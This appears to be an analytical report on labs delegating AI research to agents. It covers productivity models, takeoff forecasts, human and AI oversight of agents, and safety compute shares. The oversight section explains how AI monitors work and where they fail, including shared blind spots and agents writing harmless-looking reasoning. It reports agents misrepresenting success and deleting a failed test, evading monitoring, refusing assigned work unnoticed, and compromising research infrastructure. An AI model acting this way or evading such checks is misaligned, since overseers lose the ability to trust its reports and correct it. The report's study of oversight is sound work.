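Averages protect secrets poorly when there are only a few labs. Suppose four labs report the share of their computing power that agents control, and the government publishes an average of 40%. A lab that reported 25% can work out that the other three average 45%. With only two labs, each could work out the other's exact figure. An average can also hide the lab that matters most from the public, though not from the government, because three labs at 20% and one at 100% still average 40%.

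Another compromise is to let labs withhold their figures for a fixed time, since older information is less useful to competitors. But the same delay would leave the public further behind whenever progress sped up. If METR's estimate is right, a six-month delay at Anthropic now covers as much progress as a full year did before October 2025.

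## From delegated work to faster AI progress

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026. How much this sped up the research depends on how long people take to do the rest of the work, so a 26% share doesn't imply a 26% speed-up. How fast the models improve depends on chips as well as people.

### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists use Amdahl's law to work out how much faster a whole program runs when they speed up one part of it. The formula also works for a research team. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, with *p* measured in hours before AI, then

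speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here 1 − *p* is the time people still need for work that AI doesn't speed up, and *p*/*s* is the time the rest now takes.

If agents did 26% of the work instantly and needed no supervision, the other 74% would still take as long as before, so the team would be 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Better agents couldn't improve on this without taking over more of the work. If AI instead made 90% of the work four times as fast, the team would be 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 4), or about 3.1, times as fast.

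Anthropic's 26% isn't the right value for *p*, because Claude at least collaborates on over 90% of the work and may save time there too. Suppose Claude leads 26% of the old hours, collaborates on 65% and doesn't help with the remaining 9%. The overall speed-up then depends on two numbers that the automation index doesn't measure:

| Speed-up where Claude leads | Speed-up where Claude collaborates | Overall speed-up |
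|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 3 | 3.0 |

Making the work that Claude leads infinitely fast would add almost nothing to overall speed. Raising the speedup from 2x to 3x on work where Claude only collaborates would add far more, because most of the remaining hours go to that work. The share of work that AI leads is therefore a poor guide to overall speed until that share is much higher.

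Amdahl's law also assumes that people do the same mix of work before and after AI speeds up some of their tasks. In practice they do more of those tasks, so their output grows by more than the law predicts, although the extra output may have little value.

The work that AI doesn't help with also takes up a growing share of the week as AI speeds up the rest. If AI makes 90% of the work four times as fast, the remaining 10% grows to 31% of the shorter week. If the speedup is tenfold, it grows to 53%. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to become the important bottlenecks in this way. It wrote in September that the overall pace of progress probably wouldn't keep up with its figures on code and experiments.

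### What eight times the code could mean

Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer how much more research people at Anthropic get done from the eightfold rise in merged code per person. The estimate is Kwa's own, and others at METR disagree with it. It needs five premises:

1. A line of code merged in 2026 is as useful as a line merged before 2025, and no wordier.
2. Research needs both code and other work, such as thinking and writing, and more of one is worth less without more of the other.
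3. Researchers spent about half their time coding before they had agents.
4. AI has helped only with the code.
5. People divide their time in the way that produces the most research progress.

The simplest formula that fits is what economists call a Cobb-Douglas production function. With *C* for the amount of code and *N* for the amount of other work, the value of research is

*V* = *C*^0.5 × *N*^0.5

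If *C* rises eightfold and *N* stays the same, *V* rises by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

For the same researcher, Amdahl's law gives a speedup of only 1.8, because it counts the time saved on the old mix of work but not the value of the extra code. Valuing every new line at the time it would have taken to write by hand gives 4.5. Kwa's answer lies between the two because each extra line is worth something, but less than the one before.

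Kwa's result barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes. The amount of code a person produces is coding speed multiplied by coding time, so an eightfold rise limits how large both can be. Economists measure substitutability with a number called σ, which is 1 in the Cobb-Douglas case. Solving Kwa's equations for three values gives:

| Substitutability (σ) | Coding speed per hour, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Gain in research per person |
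|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (poor substitutes) | 23 times | 17% | 2.7 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.8 times |
| 2 (good substitutes) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.9 times |

If code and other work are poor substitutes, people use the time saved on coding to do other work, so coding must have become extremely fast for them to produce eight times as much code. If they are good substitutes, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller speedup is enough. Anthropic could narrow the range of possible speedups by publishing how much time its researchers now spend coding.

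The result is much more sensitive to the assumed share of time spent coding. If coding took up 30% of the old week, the gain is 1.9 times, and if it took up 70%, the gain is 4.3 times. Kwa asked people what share seemed reasonable and uses 50% throughout, which is roughly the median of their answers, but is very unsure of it.

The premise about usefulness is the weakest. One of Kwa's colleagues suggested that AI code might be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave about 2.7 times as much real code, and a gain of only 1.6. Kwa replies that AI rarely makes even barely useful coding work more than 25 times as fast. If people still choose to do a task at that speed, it should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as the core code they could have written by hand in the time the task used to take. This sets only a very low minimum for the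 task's value.

Kwa's central estimate of the gain is about 2.5. This is best read as an upper estimate of what the code figures alone can support, since many of the new lines are in tools and dashboards that people could do without. Kwa left out analysis and other work, so the true gain could be higher if agents also save a lot of time there.

### If staff really were four times as productive

A researcher who works twice as fast also needs enough computing power to run twice as many experiments. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* takes both labor and computing power into account to estimate how much faster progress would be if Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive. The fourfold figure is the geometric mean of the staff's answers in a poll.

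The post first defines the fourfold gain, because "productivity" could mean several things. Redwood calls the gain a fourfold "serial labor acceleration" if Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI tools and having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, but without AI. This is worth more than having four times as many staff, who would have to divide up the work and coordinate. It is also worth more than a fourfold time saving on last week's tasks, because those may include tasks that nobody would have done without AI.

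Redwood then estimates how fast Anthropic's methods improve, with *L* for the speed of labor and *C* for the computing power available for experiments:

speed of research progress = *L*^0.55 × *C*^0.45

If labor becomes four times as fast and the chips stay the same, research progress becomes about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood attributes two thirds of overall AI progress to better methods and one third to larger training runs, which faster labor doesn't make any larger. Overall progress is then ⅔ × 2.15 + ⅓, or about 1.75, times as fast. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take labor about 5.3 times as fast.

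Redwood doesn't believe the fourfold figure. Its best guess was about 1.55 times, or 1.75 times for research engineering alone, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would also give a number closer to 1.5. At 1.55, overall progress would be less than 1.2 times as fast.

If Redwood believed the fourfold figure, it would expect coding to be automated in about 1.3 years instead of four, mostly because a gain that large would mean that models were already much closer to replacing people than Redwood had thought. Redwood therefore asks Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long respondents spent answering it. It would also like answers from staff and leaders who know exactly what the different kinds of uplift mean, even if they aren't a representative sample.

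### Five times or forty?

Anthropic drew a more reassuring conclusion from the same poll. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which Redwood quotes, it wrote that doubling overall progress would take an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger than what we observe". If the observed uplift was 4, that would mean about 40. Redwood thinks about 5 would be enough, and understands that the figure is about 8 in a model by the AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*.

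These positions are easier to compare if the speed of progress is simply the speed of labor raised to some power. This is only an illustration, since neither company uses so simple a formula. The exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by the logarithm of the uplift needed for a doubling:

| Uplift needed to double progress | Exponent | Progress with an uplift of 1.55 | Progress with an uplift of 4 |
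|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (Anthropic) | 0.19 | 1.09 times | 1.3 times |
| 8 (AI Futures Project) | 0.33 | 1.16 times | 1.6 times |
| 5 (Redwood) | 0.43 | 1.21 times | 1.8 times |

The choice of exponent makes little difference if the uplift is small, but a large difference if staff are right that it is fourfold.

Anthropic's later estimate is evidence against the claim that labor must become 40 times as fast to double the speed of research. By August 2026, its central estimate was that AI had sped up its research by a factor of just below 2. With an exponent of 0.19, a factor of 1.9 would require labor to be about 30 times as fast. Staff had estimated a gain of 4 in March, and even the informal Slack polls in October averaged only about 12. With Redwood's exponent, a gain of about 4.4 would be enough. So either doubling the speed of research takes a labor gain much smaller than 40, or something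 besides faster labor caused much of the speed-up.

Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic may not have meant 40 literally, but as a score on a survey that mostly captures staff's impressions. If staff answered 4 when the true gain was 1.5, then scaling proportionally, an answer of 40 would mean a true gain of 15, which gives an exponent of 0.26.

Redwood's own figure is also uncertain, because Redwood considers exponents on labor of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible in its full formula. Doubling overall progress would require labor to be 3.7 times as fast with an exponent of 0.7 and 21 times as fast with 0.3. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much a shortage of chips slows researchers. Labs could study this by giving some teams more computing power and comparing the teams' results.

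### Have capabilities accelerated?

If delegation speeds up research, models should improve faster. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) looked for faster improvement in four measures: Epoch's capabilities index, METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a coding test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to the early data for each measure and checked how well they predicted later results, usually up to six months ahead.

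Progress had accelerated on every measure except WeirdML. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one two to three times as steep for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several curves that keep getting steeper fit the individual measures about as well, so Epoch couldn't tell whether progress had sped up once or was still speeding up.

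That acceleration began in 2024, when people still wrote nearly all of the code at Anthropic, so delegation can't have caused much of it. A new training method was enough to double or triple the pace of progress on tests that a computer can grade. Another new method could do the same, so faster progress in 2026 isn't by itself evidence that agents are responsible. However, METR's estimate that Anthropic has doubled its pace uses a baseline that starts in March 2024, so most of that doubling comes on top of the gain from reasoning models.

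Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations for Mythos Preview, which represented about six months of progress in two on Anthropic's version of the index:

- The jump was a fluke, or Anthropic was catching up after a slow period.
- Anthropic had made an unusually large training run. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large.
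- Models had learned general skills, such as planning and correcting errors, that help with tasks of any length.
- AI had made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

Todd found the first two most plausible. At the time, Todd put the gain in labor productivity at about 1.6 and the gain in overall progress at about 1.2, far too little to triple the pace. Mythos also seemed on trend when outsiders converted its score to Epoch's scale, which includes other companies' models. A jump relative to Anthropic's own past can fit steady progress across the field if Anthropic had been behind.

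Later evidence has weakened the first two explanations. Anthropic's newer internal models also improved quickly, which a fluke wouldn't explain, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the cause. The idea that Anthropic was catching up remains more plausible, because METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers.

OpenAI now has its own version of the capabilities index. Its November report lists the index as one of the outputs of its research, alongside lines of code and experiments. A lasting acceleration at both companies would be hard to explain as one catching up with the other.

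### Chips for experiments

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) puts the share below half. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas worth testing, so the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments, which are separate from the large training runs that produce finished models.

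Under Redwood's formula, if AI doubles the speed of labor and the lab also doubles its computing power for experiments, research progresses twice as fast. Faster labor alone would have made it 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast, so AI alone accounts for only 46% of the increase. Extra computing power alone would have contributed 37%, and the remaining 17% comes from having both.

Whether the extra chips should count as an effect of AI depends on the question being asked. If Anthropic bought them only because agents made them worth having, AI indirectly caused all the acceleration. But a forecast has to treat agents and chips separately, because labs can copy a better agent immediately, while chips take time to build. If progress depends on both growing together, a shortage of chips would slow it even as agents improved.

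Tadepalli concludes that the result favors rules that restrict computing power for research. OpenAI's experience suggests that such rules would have to be broad. In August 2026 the company added security restrictions to work with its Astra models. Over the following week, the computing power that Astra models used for reinforcement learning fell by 59%, but other models used 17% more, offsetting about 85% of the drop.

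### What forecasters do with delegation data

A takeoff is a period in which AI progress speeds up sharply because AI does the research. Each improvement has to make the next one come sooner, so fast progress alone is not enough. Suppose each new generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, but easy ideas run out and each generation needs 1.3 times as much research as the last. If one generation takes 12 months, the next three take 10.4, 9.0 and 7.8 months. If each generation instead needs 1.7 times as much research as the last, the next three take 13.6, 15.4 and 17.5 months, and progress slows down even though agents do more of the work each year.

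Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for Anthropic over the next year.

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts three times in 2026, increasingly because of data from inside the labs. In April it still relied on METR's time horizons. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so good that a leading lab would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

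By August the group preferred to extrapolate uplift. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the *extra* output from AI, uplift minus 1, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current coding uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The extra output has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in May 2028.

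The doubling time is the weak point of the forecast. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly out of deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. A value of 3.5 months, which the group calculated from Anthropic's staff surveys, would bring the date forward to November 2027. But Anthropic changed its questions between surveys, so part of the apparent growth may come from the new wording.

The August update also lowered the estimated probability of very fast takeoffs, because the model now includes the time it takes to train a new AI with improved methods. Brendan Halstead went further, setting a six-month minimum for takeoff in a quarter of the simulations to allow for unforeseen delays.

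METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a much larger revision in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) interpret it to mean that AI has multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, the chance of this by then was less than 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. A company with such a system and no human researchers would do better than one with the world's best researchers and no AI.

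| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extending the recent improvement in research taste (skill at choosing what to try) | July or September 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extending Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 |
| Extending the uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only simulations that reach 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

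The methods agree fairly well, but they share much of their evidence. The full model depends directly on METR's estimate, and METR wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's true speed were only 1.3 times the old one. In that case, AI alone would have made progress about 1.24 times as fast, close to what Todd believed in the spring, and much of the reason for the November revision would disappear. If the true speed were 3 times the old one, the top of METR's range, AI alone would have made progress about 2.6 times as fast, and the new dates might be too late.

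Naam argues that forecasts like these have already failed. From June to October, the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This is good evidence against fast progress in unsupervised work at OpenAI, but METR's evidence comes from Anthropic, which may be ahead. Progress can also speed up while agents still need a lot of help, as long as people get more done with agents than without them. Anthropic could help settle the dispute by publishing its agents' unaided success rates by task length, as OpenAI does.

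### What OpenAI's target for March 2028 implies

OpenAI's target is later and less ambitious than the AI Futures forecasts. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the date on a livestream in fall 2025. OpenAI now describes the system as an automated researcher that works "under human supervision" on deep learning and alignment, which is closer to level 4 on the automation scale than to level 5. A lab could meet the target while people still chose the direction and approved the results.

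OpenAI's success rates suggest that even this would require its agents to improve faster than they have so far. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's figures gives a 50% horizon (the length of task that agents complete unaided half the time) of about 0.85 hours in March 2026 and 2.2 hours in October, a doubling about every five months. If that trend continued, the horizon would be about 22 hours, or nearly three working days, in March 2028.

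The projection is rough, because it uses only two dates and researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated. Still, a research project takes months and involves many decisions about what to do next, so an automated researcher by March 2028 seems to require either a faster trend or people who keep dividing large projects into tasks of a few days.

OpenAI might also choose to go more slowly. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki has said he hopes the industry slows down. OpenAI writes that it should not necessarily pursue rapid self-improvement.

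### Readings that would change the odds

A higher share of code written by AI would say little about the chance of a fast takeoff, since that share is already near its limit. These measurements would be more informative:

| Measurement | Fast takeoff more likely | Fast takeoff less likely |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities index at several labs | Keeps getting steeper with each new model | Returns to a straight line, or rises only at Anthropic |
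| Research gained per extra chip | Agents get more out of the same chips | Progress stalls whenever chips run short |
| Work on choosing experiments | Agents start to lead it, and their choices hold up | Stays with people and fills more of their week |
| Long tasks completed unaided | Success rises quickly on tasks of several days | Success rises only on short tasks |
| Uplift on a fixed set of projects | Staff and managers both report much more than 2 | Careful studies find about 1.5 |

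The capabilities index comes closest to measuring progress, but its tests mostly have answers that a computer can check. If the index rose faster while the choice of experiments did not improve, that would suggest labs were getting faster at the kind of work they had already delegated. By Amdahl's law, the work that had not sped up would then limit overall progress, unless much faster testing made it less important to choose experiments well.

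Todd suggests watching the price of computing power as well. As agents get better, renting a chip to run them should cost more, because the chip can do more valuable work. Chip rental prices had historically fallen by about 30% a year, but they rose by 30% in the four months before Todd wrote in the spring of 2026. An advantage of this measure is that no lab can choose how to define it. But the price would also rise if ordinary customers wanted more agents for office work, so a rise alone doesn't show that AI research has sped up.

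## Human oversight of delegated research

When agents do more of the research, people have more work to check in the same number of hours, so labs combine human and automated checks. A person sets the goal and decides which files and computers the agent may use. While the agent works, an automated monitor reads its actions and can block them. The monitor also flags suspicious sessions, and people look at the most serious ones. At the end, a person reviews the result.

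Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up a filter for training data. Halfway through, the agent tries to free up disk space by deleting a shared folder, and a monitor blocks the deletion. The finished filter is twice as fast, but the engineer notices that it also throws away short documents. That change would not have triggered the monitor, and without the monitor, the engineer would have learned about the deletion too late to prevent it.

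The monitor is typically another frontier AI agent, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). It reviews the actions of the agent it monitors and the reasoning text in which that agent plans its next steps. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that effective monitoring can catch mistakes, unauthorized actions and unapproved strategies, but that the limits of many techniques are "poorly understood".

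### One blocked decision in 47,000

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at once. The company analyzed over a billion of their decisions that month and found that its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000, as 杨 reported in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*. The figures reportedly cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Monitors there reportedly flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, and about 50 high-priority cases reach people.

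If both of those are weekly figures, people see one flagged transcript in 2,000, or 0.05%. The share of all the agents' work that people see is harder to calculate because a transcript contains many decisions. If transcripts average 500 decisions each, the roughly 220 cases that reach people in a month contain about 110,000 decisions, or one in 9,000 of all the decisions the agents make. The engineers who run the agents also see some of the work, but they can't read everything.

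People couldn't check all billion decisions. At ten seconds each, that would take 2.8 million hours, a month's work for about 17,000 people. Oversight therefore depends mainly on whether the monitors choose the right 50 cases. The number could also stay at 50 because the same few reviewers have no time for more, even if agents do twice as much work next month. Anthropic would then have to hire more reviewers or raise the bar for what counts as high priority.

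### What a low block rate can hide

杨 points out that the block rate is neither an error rate nor a rate of dangerous behavior. One in 47,000 is about 21 per million, and very different combinations of agents and monitors could produce it:

| Per million decisions | Harmful | Harmful and blocked | Harmless but blocked | Harmful and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents, good monitor | 20 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
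| Unreliable agents, poor monitor | 2,000 | 20 | 1 | 1,980 |
| Reliable agents, oversensitive monitor | 1 | 1 | 20 | 0 |

Over a billion decisions, the good monitor would miss about 1,000 harmful ones and the poor monitor about two million. A falling block rate is just as ambiguous, since agents may be behaving better or doing harm that the monitor doesn't detect.

The rate also looks small because a decision is a small unit. If a session has 500 decisions, one block in 47,000 decisions could mean a block in about 1% of sessions. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a Transluce study of 8,600 real coding sessions, found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to convert, then said it had converted the tests. Anthropic's agents may behave better,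 but a block rate wouldn't reveal this kind of problem because a monitor wouldn't normally block a false summary.

People can also fail to notice when an agent does too little. According to a news item on the trading platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that Claude agents had refused parts of an assigned task, and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later.

A lab can learn much more by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor catches. If the planted actions resembled the real ones, the good monitor in the table would catch 95% of them and the poor one 1%. The lab could then read a sample of the blocked actions to see whether the monitor was oversensitive.

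People should also read some transcripts that the monitor did *not* flag. If they read 300 at random and found no serious problems, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of unflagged sessions had a serious problem they would recognize. This would take reviewers six weeks at 50 transcripts a week, but it seems well worth doing to find out whether the other figures are meaningful.

### Code review becomes the bottleneck

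In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that human review will become the bottleneck to AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude generates it. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that by Anthropic's account this has already happened. An engineer who spent five hours a week reviewing code in 2024 would need 40 hours a week to review eight times as much with the same care.

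Anthropic now has an automated Claude reviewer read every proposed code change before it can merge. In a retrospective test, the company estimated that the reviewer would have stopped about one in three of the bugs that had led to incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot site. Anthropic's engineers had missed those bugs, so automated review can catch some problems that they don't.

The finding doesn't show that Claude could replace human reviewers, because it leaves out the bugs that people caught. Suppose a codebase has 100 bugs, and people catch 70. Claude would catch 10 of the 30 they missed. If Claude would also catch 50 of the other 70, then 40 bugs get through with Claude alone, 30 with people alone, and 20 with both. Anthropic could measure Claude's catch rate on the bugs that people caught by running the automated reviewer on old changes that human reviewers sent back.

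The most detailed evidence on what happens when review can't keep up comes from outside the labs. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year by using AI. They roughly managed it in ten months:

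| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a comment written by a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The company's number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while its number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. That understates the change in volume. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold, from 11 to about 99. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the amount of code that no person reviewed probably rose even more.

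The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved twice as many without comment. A silent approval can follow a careful reading, but reviewers with twice as many pull requests to review probably read some of them less carefully.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and automated review may be part of the reason. But He and colleagues warn that reverts miss many defects, as well as code that is hard to maintain. Developers revert a change only after someone notices a problem with it, and fewer people were reading the changes.

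Reverts would be an even weaker signal at a frontier lab. Customers complain when a customer-support product breaks, but a bug in an experiment may produce a false result that looks plausible, and researchers who believe the result have no reason to revert the code. In Epoch's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low and reported the missing answers as a finding.

Even when a person reviews a change, AI may have shaped what they know about it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found that 79% used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the AI's explanation leaves out the faulty part of the code, the reviewer may approve the change without looking at that part.

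### AI monitors and shared blind spots

Some of OpenAI's researchers already rely on agents to read other agents' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes one of them, Daniel Selsam, as writing "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another wrote that there was no choice but to have a second copy of the Astra model read the first copy's output.

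The case for AI monitors is strong. They can check a billion decisions a month, and a lab that runs more agents can run more monitors too. Monitoring is also often easier than doing the work, since spotting a deleted test takes less skill than fixing the code that made it fail. A lab can therefore hope that even an imperfect monitor will catch most problems, and that several together will catch nearly all.

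That hope depends on the monitors making different mistakes. Suppose each one misses 10% of harmful actions. If their mistakes are independent, *n* monitors all miss the same action with a probability of 0.1ⁿ. But if there is a share *c* of harmful actions that none of them can recognize, the probability is

*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1ⁿ

With *c* at 5%, adding monitors soon stops helping:

| Monitors | Missed if mistakes are independent | Missed if 5% are invisible to all |
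|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 6.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.1% |

Monitors that are copies of the same model are likely to share blind spots. If the agent they monitor is also that model, as when Claude judges Claude's sessions, they probably share its blind spots too. Using another company's model as a monitor would help, though models trained on similar data may still share some errors. People make different mistakes from models, which is a good reason to have them read a random sample of the work as well as what the monitors flag.

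Shared errors are a problem even with well-meaning agents, but an agent trying to avoid detection would be more dangerous because it could look for what the monitor misses. Monitors often detect bad intentions by reading an agent's reasoning, which works only if that reasoning is honest. If training rewards a model for how its reasoning looks, the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Webull reported that Anthropic had accidentally included reasoning text in the reward calculations for at least 2.7% of training episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and that the company aimed to cut this to below 0.1%.

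AISI tests frontier models before release and tracks the properties that make it possible to monitor them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Labs are thus becoming more dependent on AI monitors as agents become harder to monitor.

In July 2026 OpenAI paused some of its training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The pause is evidence that people at OpenAI could still stop the work and were willing to accept the delay, but the existing safeguards had not prevented the compromise, which is evidence that they were inadequate. AI monitors are probably the only practical way to watch this many agents, but a lab shouldn't rely on them unless people test them regularly and can reliably shut agents down.

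### Signs that oversight is falling behind

The most useful warning would be a fall in the share of planted problems that monitors catch, especially if it fell each time a lab introduced a stronger agent. GovAI's proposed metrics include tests of this kind. A lab would need to reuse some of the planted problems from one test to the next, because otherwise the share could fall just because the new problems were harder.

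Labs could also report how much important work no person has examined, such as the share of changes to training recipes or monitoring systems that merge without a human comment. This would be much more informative than a single percentage for all code, because nobody needs to read every line of a temporary dashboard. The time between a serious mistake and its discovery would also be much more informative. If that time grew from two days to two weeks, a lab improving its models at double speed would have much more work to redo.

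How often people correct agents is a less helpful measure, since it also falls when people stop checking their work. Bodkin and colleagues object that no figure Anthropic or OpenAI publishes, including this one, measures whether staff understand what their agents have built. They found that in leading open-source AI projects, code output had grown while human review comments per line had fallen. They also cite a randomized experiment in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood it less well, so delegation may erode the skills that supervisors need.

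They propose a "comprehension audit", similar to a thesis defense. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work, such as a change to a training recipe, and ask the people responsible to explain it without help from AI. At least one of those people would have to thoroughly understand each part of the design and how the code behaves. They would only need to be familiar with the main findings, and nobody would have to explain the model's internal workings beyond what the field understands. If they failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would have its permission to release anything suspended.

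Auditors wouldn't need to examine every project. If nobody understood 20% of a lab's projects, ten random audits would have an 89% chance of finding at least one of them. If the share were 5%, the chance would be 40%. Audits would take time from people whose attention is already scarce, and someone can understand a project well and still overlook a subtle fault. But they would reveal when a team had approved work it could not explain, which monitors can't detect.

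Bodkin and colleagues also note that neither company has said at what level of its published measures it would limit its use of agents. A lab could commit in advance, for example, to stop adding agents whenever its monitors catch fewer than 95% of planted problems. Without such a commitment, it could publish accurate figures every month while its oversight got steadily worse.

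## How much delegated research goes to safety

Labs need safety research to build better monitors and train models that behave well, and agents can help with it as they do with capabilities research. If agents speed up both kinds of research equally, safety at least doesn't fall further behind. If they speed up capabilities more, labs will build stronger models before they know how to control them. There is little evidence about which is happening, and Chan and colleagues note that it's unclear whether AI has raised the productivity of safety teams as much as that of other teams.

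### One week in July

From July 13 to July 20, 2026, safety accounted for about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and about 12% of the computing power used in AI-driven research. Anthropic published these figures in September alongside its automation index.

Safety's share of AI-driven research (12%) is higher than its share of all research compute (6%), which might suggest that safety researchers delegate more than their colleagues. If AI-driven research used 20 of every 100 units of research compute, safety would have used 2.4 of those 20 units, or 40% of its total of 6. Everyone else would have used 17.6, or about 19% of their total of 94. The ratio between these two percentages is about two to one however large the AI-driven part is.

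But large training runs could explain the whole difference. If people directed one run that used 50 of the 100 units, and every team delegated all of its remaining work to AI, safety would have 6% of the total and 12% of the AI-driven part.

Compute is also a poor measure of effort. According to IT之家, Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model. If a fifth of a lab's researchers worked on safety and each used a quarter as much compute as a colleague on another team, safety would account for 6% of the compute. The share could also be 6% because safety researchers can't get enough chips for the experiments they want to run. Anthropic could help readers distinguish these explanations by publishing the number of people on each team and how long their experiments wait in the queue.

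The sample also covers only one week, so a large training run that started or ended then could have moved safety's share by several percentage points.

### Work that serves both purposes

Much of a lab's research makes models both safer and more useful. A model that follows instructions more reliably is less likely to delete the wrong folder, and customers will pay more for it. Suppose 6% of a lab's compute goes to pure safety work and another 10% to work that serves both purposes. The lab could report a safety share of 6% or 16%.

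Anthropic calls its figures conservative, which they would be if the safety total left out work that also improves capabilities. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes a rule of this kind for all labs, under which any work that improves capabilities would count as capabilities research, even if it also improves safety. Labs would log every job on their chips and sort the jobs using both AI and human judgment. An outside auditor would check the totals before the labs published them, perhaps every two weeks.

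The strictness makes sense if someone intends to limit capabilities research, because labs would then have a reason to relabel it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue that it's better to count some harmless work as capabilities research than to miss work that speeds up AI progress. The simplest definition would count everything a lab does. They prefer a narrower one, partly so that labs under a limit could use their remaining compute for safety.

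The strict rule is less suited to judging whether a lab neglects safety. OpenAI wrote in September that it had moved safety work "deeper into the model lifecycle" and now requires stronger evidence of aligned behavior throughout training. Under the strict rule, a lab that built safety into its main training runs could appear to do less safety research than one that kept it in a separate team. Reporting mixed work as a third category would avoid this.

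OpenAI's September report doesn't include a safety share to compare with Anthropic's. It divides reinforcement learning compute by type of model, not by purpose. In Larsen and Dean's example of a disclosure, 64% of all compute goes to capabilities research and 4% to other research, so other research gets about 6% of research compute. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but the example is an illustration, not data from a lab.

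### Nine agents and a weak supervisor

Anthropic's best-known example of delegated safety research is about whether a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, a problem that may become pressing as models improve. In experiments, a weak model stands in for the human supervisor. It labels training examples, some of them incorrectly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. Researchers hope the stronger model will outperform the weak one.

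Researchers score a method by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

gap recovered = (result − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

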